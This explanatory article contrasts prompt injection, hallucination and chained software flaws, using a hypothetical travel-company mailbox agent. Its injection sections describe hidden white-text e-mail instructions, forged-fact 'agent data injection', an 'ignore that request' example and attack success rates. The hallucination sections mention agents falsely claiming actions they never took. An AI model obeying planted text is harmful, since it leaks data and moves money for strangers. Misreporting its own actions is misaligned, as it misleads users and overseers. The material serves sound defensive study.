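# Prompt injection, hallucination and chained software vulnerabilities: telling three AI failures apart in a crisis

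## What are the three failures, and what do they have in common?

Prompt injection, hallucination and vulnerability chains are three causes of failure in artificial intelligence (AI) products. Any of them may be the reason a chatbot gives a customer a false answer, leaks somebody's data or makes a payment nobody asked for. The company running the chatbot usually has to act before it knows which one is responsible.

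Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text meant to steer the AI model. Hallucination is an error the model makes without an attacker. A vulnerability chain is a fault in ordinary software and may not involve an AI model at all. All three come to light when a customer or journalist sees a product misbehave, and from outside the misbehaviour can look much the same whatever caused it.

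### Models, context and agents

Most of these products run on a large language model (LLM), which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token from probabilities it computes from the text before it. The model can use only what it learned in training and its context, which is all the text the product supplies for one response: the developer's instructions, the user's message, results from other software and, often, retrieved documents. To retrieve documents, the product searches a store of files for passages relevant to the question and copies them into the context, so that the model can answer from this year's baggage rules, for example, rather than whatever rules were in its training data.

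Some of that text is untrusted content, meaning that someone other than the developer or the user may have written it. An e-mail from a member of the public, for example, sits in the same context as the developer's instructions. A person would keep the two apart without thinking. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that an LLM has no such separation built in, because it treats both instructions and data as text from which to predict the next token.

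An agent is an LLM with tools attached, so its output can send mail, change records or run code. When a plain chatbot goes wrong, it only produces bad text, but an agent may also have taken actions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, compares the definitions used by the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It concludes that the difference between an AI system and an agent is small but important for such reports. One reason is that there is more to record. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that an LLM incident may involve prompts, retrieved documents, stored memories, model versions, tool calls, credentials and outside services, among other things, and that several of these may combine to form the root cause.

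### Flaws, incidents and the work of responders

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to cross a security boundary. An exploit is a working method of doing so. An incident is an event, whereas a vulnerability can exist in a program for years without harming anyone.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes events, adverse events and cybersecurity incidents in its guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). An event is anything observable that involves computing equipment, such as a login. An adverse event is one with a bad consequence, whatever the cause, including a power cut. A cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information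 or of a system, or one that violates law or security policy. An imminent threat of either also counts. In one of the guidance's examples, an attacker finds a new vulnerability in network equipment and uses it to gain access to communications. The vulnerability already existed, but the incident starts when the attacker uses it.

Sean McGregor encountered the same distinction in 2018, when he needed a name for the entries in a spreadsheet that grew into the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In his slides, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), he rejects "accidents" because it leaves out intended harms, and "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" because they are "not event-y".

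Even specialists can blur the line between a software flaw and an incident. OWASP, a software-security organisation, publishes a Top 10 of risks for LLM applications. Two members of its working group, Lambros and Wilson (2026), checked the ranking against public records in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They collected 7,714 of what they call incidents and could label 6,639 of them. Of these, 6,297 came from vulnerability databases, including the CVE list, which gives each recognised vulnerability a public identifier. An entry in such a database typically describes a flaw and its patch, and it need not involve a victim. Only the other 342 came from AIAAIC, a collection of reported AI harms and controversies. The corpus is therefore useful for seeing what sorts of flaw turn up, but not for measuring how much harm they have done.

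Incident responders divide their work into phases. NIST's 2012 guide had four: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues have since replaced it with a model of six continuous functions. They argue that incidents that once took a day or two to resolve now often take weeks or months, and that lessons should not have to wait until the end. They let organisations use whichever model suits them, and the older phases are easier to use for following a single case.

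The phases are preparation, detection, containment, repair and review. Preparation covers everything a company settles in advance, such as who has authority to shut a service down. Detection means noticing that something is wrong and working out whether it is an incident. With AI products this often depends on people. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Containment stops further harm before anyone has repaired the cause. Repair removes the cause and restores the service. In review, the company asks what it should change.

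### The travel company

Suppose a travel company puts an LLM agent in charge of its customer mailbox. The agent reads customers' e-mails, looks up bookings and can issue refunds. This design is convenient but risky, because anyone can e-mail the agent and one of its tools moves money. David C passes on the advice that a model that processes mail from strangers should have no access to privileged tools.

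A customer writes to ask when her flight leaves. The reply contains the correct time, along with the name, hotel and travel dates of a man she has never heard of and a note that his refund is on its way. She forwards it to the company and asks what is going on, and nobody there knows yet whether the man exists.

**Prompt injection** is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's wishes instead of those of the developer or user. It is direct if the attacker types it in and indirect if he plants it in content that the model reads, for which the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives web pages, documents, e-mails and support tickets as examples. A job applicant might hide a line in his CV that tells a recruiter's software to approve him for interview. Nobody on the staff need be able to see such a line: according to OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, it is enough that the model can parse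 it. At the travel company, the assistant may have come across an e-mail, while searching the mailbox, that told it to copy other people's bookings into its replies. (A jailbreak is a near relation, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Usage varies, and the UK government's guidance *AI Insights* draws the line between the two elsewhere.)

A **hallucination** is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that the model produces without anyone planting it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) calls it confabulation. If this is what happened at the travel company, the model made up the man, his hotel and his refund, and described them as fluently as the flight time, which was correct.

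**A vulnerability chain** is two or more vulnerabilities that an attacker uses in sequence, each supplying what the next one needs. Nelson and colleagues describe an incident with this stepwise pattern that involves no AI, though they do not name the flaws behind it. An intruder enters a business network, steals credentials there and uses them to make industrial control systems shut down machinery. In the travel company's case, an intruder may have used one flaw in the website to obtain a staff password and another in the booking software to move records between accounts. The assistant would then have looked up the customer's bookings and accurately reported what it found.

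| | Prompt injection | Hallucination | Vulnerability chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an attacker? | Yes, the person who wrote the injected text | No | Yes, once someone uses the chain; the flaws exist without one |
| Where does the defect lie? | In the model, which has no firm boundary between instructions and data, and in a product that relies on one | In the model's own production of text | In ordinary software or its configuration |
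| What goes wrong? | The model follows the attacker's wishes | The model states something false or unsupported | The attacker crosses security boundaries, one flaw opening the way to the next |
| Does a complete repair exist? | None known; developers can reduce the likelihood and the damage | None known; the errors have become less common | Usually, once someone has found the flaws |

The last row matters most to a company in trouble and is also the least settled. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old software flaw in which a database treats text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can eliminate that flaw by sending the command and the data separately. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix, though this is an expert's judgement, not a proof. But according to the second key update of the *International AI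 Safety Report* (2025), the success rates of prompt-injection attacks have declined over time. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the next edition, includes hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. These trends don't help a company much during a crisis, when it has one strange reply to explain and even a rarer failure is still possible.

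The outlook is better for a vulnerability chain. Each flaw supplies what the next one needs, so repairing any one of them breaks that chain. Attackers can still use the other flaws in other ways until somebody repairs those too.

NIST's planning separates prompt injection from hallucination. At a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories of incident, and they plan separate guidance for each. "AI under attack" covers incidents in which someone compromises the security of an AI system, and prompt injection is the first example on their list. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm that arises in other ways from the use or failure of AI, including hallucinations. A vulnerability chain belongs under "AI under attack" if it runs through the servers or suppliers behind an AI system, but if it involves no AI, it falls outside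 both categories and is a matter for ordinary cybersecurity.

At the same workshop, McGregor used three groups: security incidents, in which the AI system is the target; misuse, in which people intend the harm; and accidents. He also pointed out that the groups can overlap. If the operator of a hosted model has decided that it should not serve a certain request, a user who gets the request through has both misused the model and caused a security incident.

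### What counts as an AI incident

The most widely borrowed definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD. Its article *Name it to tame it* defines one as an event or series of events in which at least one AI system causes harm, directly or indirectly, because of how people developed or used it or because it malfunctioned. The harm must be of one of these kinds: injury or damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. If the harm is only potential, the OECD calls it an AI hazard.

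The definition doesn't specify a cause, so all three failures can qualify. It does require one of the harms it lists, and whether the travel company's case meets that requirement depends on whether the man is real, which nobody yet knows. If he is, the assistant has disclosed his personal details to a stranger, which is arguably a breach of legal obligations that protect his rights. If the model made him up, the customer was puzzled and lost a few minutes, which is hard to match to any harm on the list, so the company has had at most a hazard.

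Other bodies would count the second case more readily. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions in use and find that they differ on whether to count harm that nearly happened. The AI Incident Database accepts an alleged "near harm". The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", and that definition is based mainly on harm that has occurred. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires death, injury or other actual harm for most of its "critical safety incidents". But it also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone has been hurt. New York has adopted California's definition.

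There is also no agreed way to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still unclear when an incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the travel assistant sent forty such replies before the customer complained, the company might report one incident or forty, depending on which organization's form it fills in.

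## How does prompt injection work, and why can it not simply be patched?

### From a stranger's e-mail to a refund

If the man in the travel company's reply is real and an indirect injection caused the leak, it would have happened roughly like this.

An attacker with no account at a company sends it an email. Most of the email is an ordinary question about baggage on a certain flight, but one paragraph, in white text on a white background, contains instructions for any software reading it to refund a particular booking and confirm the details in its next reply. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls the harmless part the carrier. It has to look normal to any employee who opens the email. It also has to be relevant enough to someone's question for the product to retrieve it, or the attack fails.

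Next, the agent fetches the e-mail. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop an agent runs in. The product sends the context to the model, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, the product runs it, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model. Here, a customer has asked when her flight leaves. The model requests a mailbox search for the flight number, and the search returns the stranger's message along with hers.

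The developer's instructions, the customer's question and the stranger's paragraph are now in one context. Products usually mark where each part begins with labels or punctuation, but those marks are text too. The model processes all the text together, and a sentence worded as an instruction can make the model more likely to follow it, whoever wrote it. So the model outputs a refund request.

The product runs that request. The refund tool confirms that the request comes from the agent and issues the refund. The attacker had no permission to issue refunds, but the agent did. The model then writes up the booking details, following the instructions in the hidden paragraph. The reply goes to the customer because her question triggered the search, though the attacker may well have expected to receive it himself.

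Choi and colleagues also put this in a formula. Slightly simplified, write I for the instructions, D for the data the agent has gathered and A for the attacker's text. The attack works if

LLM(I, D + A) ≈ LLM(I + A, D)

When A appears somewhere in the data, the model's output is almost the same as if the developer or user had given A as an instruction.

### Direct injection and jailbreaks

Unlike direct injection, indirect injection reaches other people's agents, and it takes little effort to spread because one planted page can affect every agent that reads it. It also seems harder to train against. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, about 0.05% of direct attacks on its model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones.

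A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon. The refund didn't require this, because issuing refunds is part of the agent's job. McHugh calls the first "alignment bypass" and the second "capability abuse", and notes that one attack can involve both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September, also reports separate tests for the two. The jailbreak tests check whether the model gives harmful assistance, and the indirect-injection tests check whether someone else's text has diverted an agent from the user's request.

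### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate text into French. The text included an instruction to ignore that request and output a joke instead, and GPT-3 followed it. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the term "prompt injection". Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, also describes a Twitter bot that a recruitment start-up released, which used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Users soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president. McHugh, who works at the security company Preamble, writes that his team had already found the flaw and called it "command injection". Preamble has an interest in the claim, but McHugh credits Willison with coming up with "prompt injection" independently.

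Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. A carelessly written website builds its database command by pasting in whatever name a visitor types. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest. The fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command, whatever characters it contains.

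Willison at first hoped LLMs could have something similar, with separate slots for instructions and data. One version of GPT-3 already had both slots, but text in the data slot could still override the instructions. Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), four days after coining the term, that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added to his first post that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with current LLM designs.

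David C turned this into advice for security staff in December 2025. He lists the approaches researchers are trying: detecting injections, training models to prioritize instructions over data, and marking data so the model can tell it from instructions. He argues that all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

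He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy" instead, an older term for a program that outsiders can get to use its authority for things they aren't allowed to do themselves. Programmers can normally fix such a program, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable", so a company should plan for the worst an attacker could do with the agent's tools. By this reasoning, the travel company has come close to putting a refund button on its public website for anyone to press.

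The argument is about how current models work and doesn't establish how often attacks succeed in practice. Training has lowered that rate considerably. Choi and colleagues ran 935 ordinary injection attacks against an agent that used GPT-5.2, with no defence beyond the model's own training, and only 0.2% worked.

### Forged facts instead of orders

The same team then attacked the agent with agent data injection, which they introduced in July 2026. The attacker forges a fact that the agent relies on, without giving the agent any instructions or changing the user's task.

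An e-mail reaches the model in labelled parts. The mail system supplies some, such as the sender's address, and the sender writes others, such as the body. The attacker words the body so that the model mistakes part of it for a second message from someone else. An ordinary program would not make this mistake, because it reads the punctuation between the parts by strict rules. An LLM interprets punctuation by probability, as it does all text, and Choi and colleagues found that even a poor imitation of the punctuation often worked. In terms of the formula above, the model handles A as part of the trustworthy data instead of as part of I.

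At the travel company, the forged message might appear to come from the head of finance and approve a refund. If the agent paid it, it would still be following the company's instruction to pay refunds that finance has approved.

The researchers tested the method on real products. A planted product review led browser agents to press "Buy Now" when they were supposed to open more reviews. A comment with a forged author led coding agents to propose running a stranger's command on a developer's computer. These products mostly ask the user for approval first, but the coding agents justified the command with the forged fact, so the request looked routine. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the review attack because it gives each button a random code that an attacker cannot guess.

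These attacks succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attempts on the GPT-5.2 agent. A detector that had flagged about a third of the ordinary injections flagged none of these, because they contained no suspicious order. The models in the study date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed the attack as valid, that the researchers had heard of no fix, and that nobody has publicly reported criminals using it.

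### Limiting what the model can do

David C advises surrounding the model with ordinary software that restricts its actions, however badly the model goes wrong. Several designs do this, and they are the best test of his claim that no complete fix for prompt injection is in sight.

One defence splits the work between two models. The first plans the task and calls the tools but never reads untrusted content. The second reads that content, such as a stranger's e-mail, but has no tools and can only return items such as a date or a booking number. CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, can also record where each item came from. Before any tool runs, ordinary code checks that record against a policy, for instance that an account number from a stranger's e-mail must never go into a payment. An attacker cannot get around this check by rewording the e-mail.

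Choi and colleagues measured how well this works against forged facts. With two models and no record of origins, a quarter of the attacks still succeeded, because the second model read the forged data and passed on false values. The strictest version of CaMeL stopped all 108 attacks, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Two lighter defences reduced task completion much less. With random codes added to the labels in the data, the agent completed 83.3% of its tasks and 28.7% of the attacks succeeded. With Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, the agent completed 81.4% of its tasks and 22.2% of the attacks succeeded.

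PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's own design, FIDES, as preventing indirect injection deterministically, again by controlling where information may flow. *The Devil is in the Context*, by Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Microsoft, describes attacks that such designs can miss. The injected text may come from a source that the policy trusts, such as a colleague with bad intentions. It may also plant a rule in the agent's long-term memory that looks like trusted guidance in a later session.

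Their paper also explains why no filter could identify an injection by inspecting the text alone. They imagine a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user asked for a summary, but the same sentence is a legitimate instruction if the user asked the agent to carry out what the document says.

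So David C's comparison mostly holds. A parameterised query completely prevents SQL injection without limiting what the website can do, and nobody has shown an equivalent for LLMs. But a company can make a particular action safer by restricting it. The travel agent could look up flights freely, while ordinary code allowed refunds only to the card that paid for the booking. An injected e-mail could still trigger an unwanted refund, but the money would go back to the customer.

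### Vulnerability or weakness

Security staff usually distinguish a vulnerability, which belongs to a particular product and which someone can number and patch, from a weakness, a general kind of defect that produces vulnerabilities. Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into either category. David C calls it a class of vulnerability, but for the confused deputy he refers readers to a public catalogue of weaknesses.

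The Hacker News describes one prompt injection problem that was patched and another that has no clean patch. Microsoft patched EchoLeak, a flaw in its 365 Copilot assistant that has its own CVE number. Researchers also showed that a public post on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, could steer an agent into leaking a private project, which the article describes as a design problem.

It seems most sensible to call the model's inability to keep instructions and data apart a weakness, and to say that a product has a vulnerability if it lets a planted e-mail send its files to a stranger. The product's developer can close that route. A company that reads "patched" in a notice about an injection flaw can therefore conclude that one route is closed, but the model behind it is probably as open to injection as before.

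Some attacks on agents exploit ordinary software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reviewed four attacks that researchers published within about ten days in July and wrote that "None is a lone bug". But one of the four depended on a missing check, which a developer can add. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, never verified that a click came from the user, so another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail.

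### How common it is

Google searched the public web for prompt injections using Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of two to three billion pages. The team searched for typical phrases, used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged in its context, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the first matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

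Much of the remainder was pranks, notes to AI summarisers and attempts by businesses to get assistants to recommend them. Some pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but most of these attempts were crude and Google thought they were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

That increase is relative, and Google gives no totals, so the number of malicious pages may still be very small. The scan would also have missed unusual wording, most social media and anything behind a login. It provides no evidence about e-mail, where the travel company would encounter prompt injection.

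Other discoveries suggest that attackers are becoming more serious. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a page, found by the security firm Forcepoint, with a complete PayPal transaction written out for any agent able to pay. Forcepoint also saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. By July, another firm, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026). In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

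Attackers also plant instructions in the add-ons that companies install for their agents. The security vendor Ox Security examined more than 540,000 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the firm found prompt injection or a related trick in 26% of the "agent skills" (packages of instructions that teach an agent a task) it had flagged as suspicious. The share among all skills must be lower. Forcepoint, Zscaler and Ox all sell protection, so they have a commercial interest in the threat, but the pages and packages they describe do exist.

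### Why a low success rate is not safety

Developers now publish the success rates of attacks on their models, and the rates have fallen fast. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, which used 1,810 attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra within 15 attempts at a scenario, compared with 27.0% against Sol.

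*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, which are lower still at 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's 2.0% should not be compared directly with OpenAI's 8.5% because the two tests differ. Anthropic's comparison gives Sol 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's gives it 27.0%.

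Gray Swan collects such attacks through public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large one. They include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so some of the companies being tested helped write up the results.

A single-attempt rate matters less than it seems to, because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, it fails with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, all of 100 attempts fail with probability 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 0.37. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with probability

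1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

or 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, as published results for three Claude models show. The last column gives what independence would predict from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | 38% in 10; 99% in 100 |
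| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% in 15 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat and the third from Schneier. The 63% that appears both here and in the calculation is a coincidence. The measured figures are lower than independent attempts would produce, most likely because a single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard scenarios. Suppose injection always succeeds in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the other ninety-nine. The average success rate is 1% after one attempt at each scenario, and still 1% after a hundred. The simple formula therefore overstates the danger in any one scenario, but an attacker who finds the vulnerable scenario can exploit it every time.

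The setting makes a large difference too. Attacks succeeded so often against Opus 4.6 when it operated a screen, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. A company assessing its own risk needs the figure for the kind of product it runs, and even that figure covers only the attacks tested. Chang and colleagues classified the attacks in nine benchmarks by properties such as whether the text is visible and whether it takes effect only when a condition is met. Most of the benchmarks covered a small part of the range, and all nine together left 13% of the possible pairings of properties untested.

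Training can be too narrow in the same way. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger set did worse against new attacks, which at its worst succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers attributed this at least partly to the larger set repeating the same few tricks in different words.

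They then built a system that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques. On a public set of everyday agent tasks, stock attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against models trained with this system. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the team had chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them.

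## Why do language models hallucinate when nobody is attacking them?

If nobody attacked the travel company, the model may have made up the man in the reply, largely because of how developers train such models.

### Why false statements come out fluent

A model's training begins with pretraining, which adjusts the model to give a high probability to whatever comes next in a huge collection of text. Booking confirmations in that collection have much the same form. A name follows the greeting, a hotel follows "you are staying at", and dates follow the hotel. The model learns this form well because it recurs. The names differ each time, so for a booking it has no information about, the model can only spread its probability over many plausible names. The product picks one, and the sentence reads as smoothly as it would with a real customer's name. Coding assistants can invent the names of software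 packages in the same way.

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, includes Claude Sonnet 4's answers when asked what "PGGB" stands for. One answer was "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which fits the letters but doesn't exist.

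### Four ways to get a baggage allowance wrong

Suppose the travel assistant tells a customer that she may check in a 23 kg bag, and the airline's limit is 20 kg.

If the model answered from its training alone, it made a false statement about the world. If the product had retrieved the current rules, which give 20 kg, and the model still wrote 23, its answer was also unfaithful to a document in its context. VentureBeat's *The 70% factuality ceiling* describes how Google's researchers distinguish "world knowledge factuality", which is getting facts right from memory or the web, from "contextual factuality", which is keeping to the data supplied. An answer can also be unfaithful but true if the model adds a correct detail that the document doesn't contain.

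If the product retrieved last year's rules, which gave 23 kg, the model summarised them correctly and the fault is in the company's files. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, counts this as a hallucination, but the falsehood was already in the source and the system wrongly treated a joke as evidence. Shao also mentions Air Canada's chatbot, whose wrong answer about bereavement fares had legal consequences for the airline. Any of these errors would have given the customer wrong information.

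An agent can also make false statements about its own actions. It might write "I have added a 23 kg bag to your booking" without having called the booking tool. Checking that claim requires the product's record of tool calls, because no airline document can settle it. The same applies to the refund in the mysterious reply. If the record shows no refund request, the model invented the refund as well as the man. If the refund tool wrongly returned "success", the model reported the tool's result accurately.

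### From sorting statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, try to explain why a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Pretraining aims for a model that matches the whole range of text people write, and the researchers show that a model that does this reasonably well will make some errors. Their argument links producing statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. A model could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting its error-free training text, but it would not match the range of text people write.

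Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random false ones. The testers use the model to sort them: they label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and invalid otherwise. Write err for the share of false statements in the model's own output, and err_sort for the share of test statements that end up with the wrong label. Then

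err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, usually far smaller than |E|. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often statements above the threshold appear in the model's output and how often they appear in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the text.

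The result follows from the two ways the sorting can go wrong. If a false statement is above the threshold, the model produces it with at least the threshold probability. If valid statements are below the threshold, a calibrated model still produces below-threshold statements about as often as they occur in the training text. Each valid statement there has only a tiny probability, so most of that output must be false.

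Take a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text, and a model that has to name a date. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so every date gets the label "invalid". The label is correct for all the false dates and wrong for the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_sort is 1/2. With δ at zero,

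err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7%

The model will in fact name a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also about 99.7%.

Kalai and colleagues think these errors come from fitting any model to the distribution of language, though a particular design can add more. People often blame hallucination on models producing text one token at a time, because a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with something, but the argument here doesn't depend on that.

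### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many such gaps a model has, the researchers build on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which used an idea from Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once should expect to see more new ones.

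For training text, this means that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The single mentions indicate how many facts are missing from the text altogether, so a model could remember every fact mentioned once and still have that error rate. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears often. The exact bound subtracts corrections that depend on the number of training examples and possible answers. For birthdays and a billion examples, these corrections come to about one percentage point, plus δ.

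The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, where there is no pattern to learn, and other errors have other causes. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The information was in the question, but the model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text and do worse on questions unlike anything in it.

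### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers post-train a model, partly to stop it stating falsehoods with confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks work against this goal, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 1% chance of being right would average 0.01 points by guessing and none by abstaining, so developers who train for high scores will favour models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

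They propose putting a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions of each test. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2 here, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. The table gives the expected score for other combinations, and a negative number means that "I don't know" is the better response.

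| Chance that the answer is right | Usual marking, no penalty | Threshold 0.5, penalty 1 | Threshold 0.75, penalty 3 | Threshold 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The researchers want this rule in the mainstream tests that developers compete on. They argue that a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

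The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from how people mark tests. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. A developer can also penalise wrong answers in its own training, whatever the public leaderboards reward. Some tests have begun to change too. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page describes a benchmark of legal work that gives no credit to a document containing a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

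### Rates in 2026

The AA-Omniscience test itself puts a price on wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no documents or tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident. Another model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

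incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

so it leaves out every question the model got right. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly, which tied for the best result, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. That does not mean 81% of its answers were false. It failed to give a fully correct answer to 61% of the questions, and 81% of those is about 49% of the whole test.

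Artificial Analysis reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in the October 2026 version, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% of the questions right. Carbon had the best net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong), at 54. Its net score and hallucination rate imply that it answered roughly 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and mostly declined the rest.

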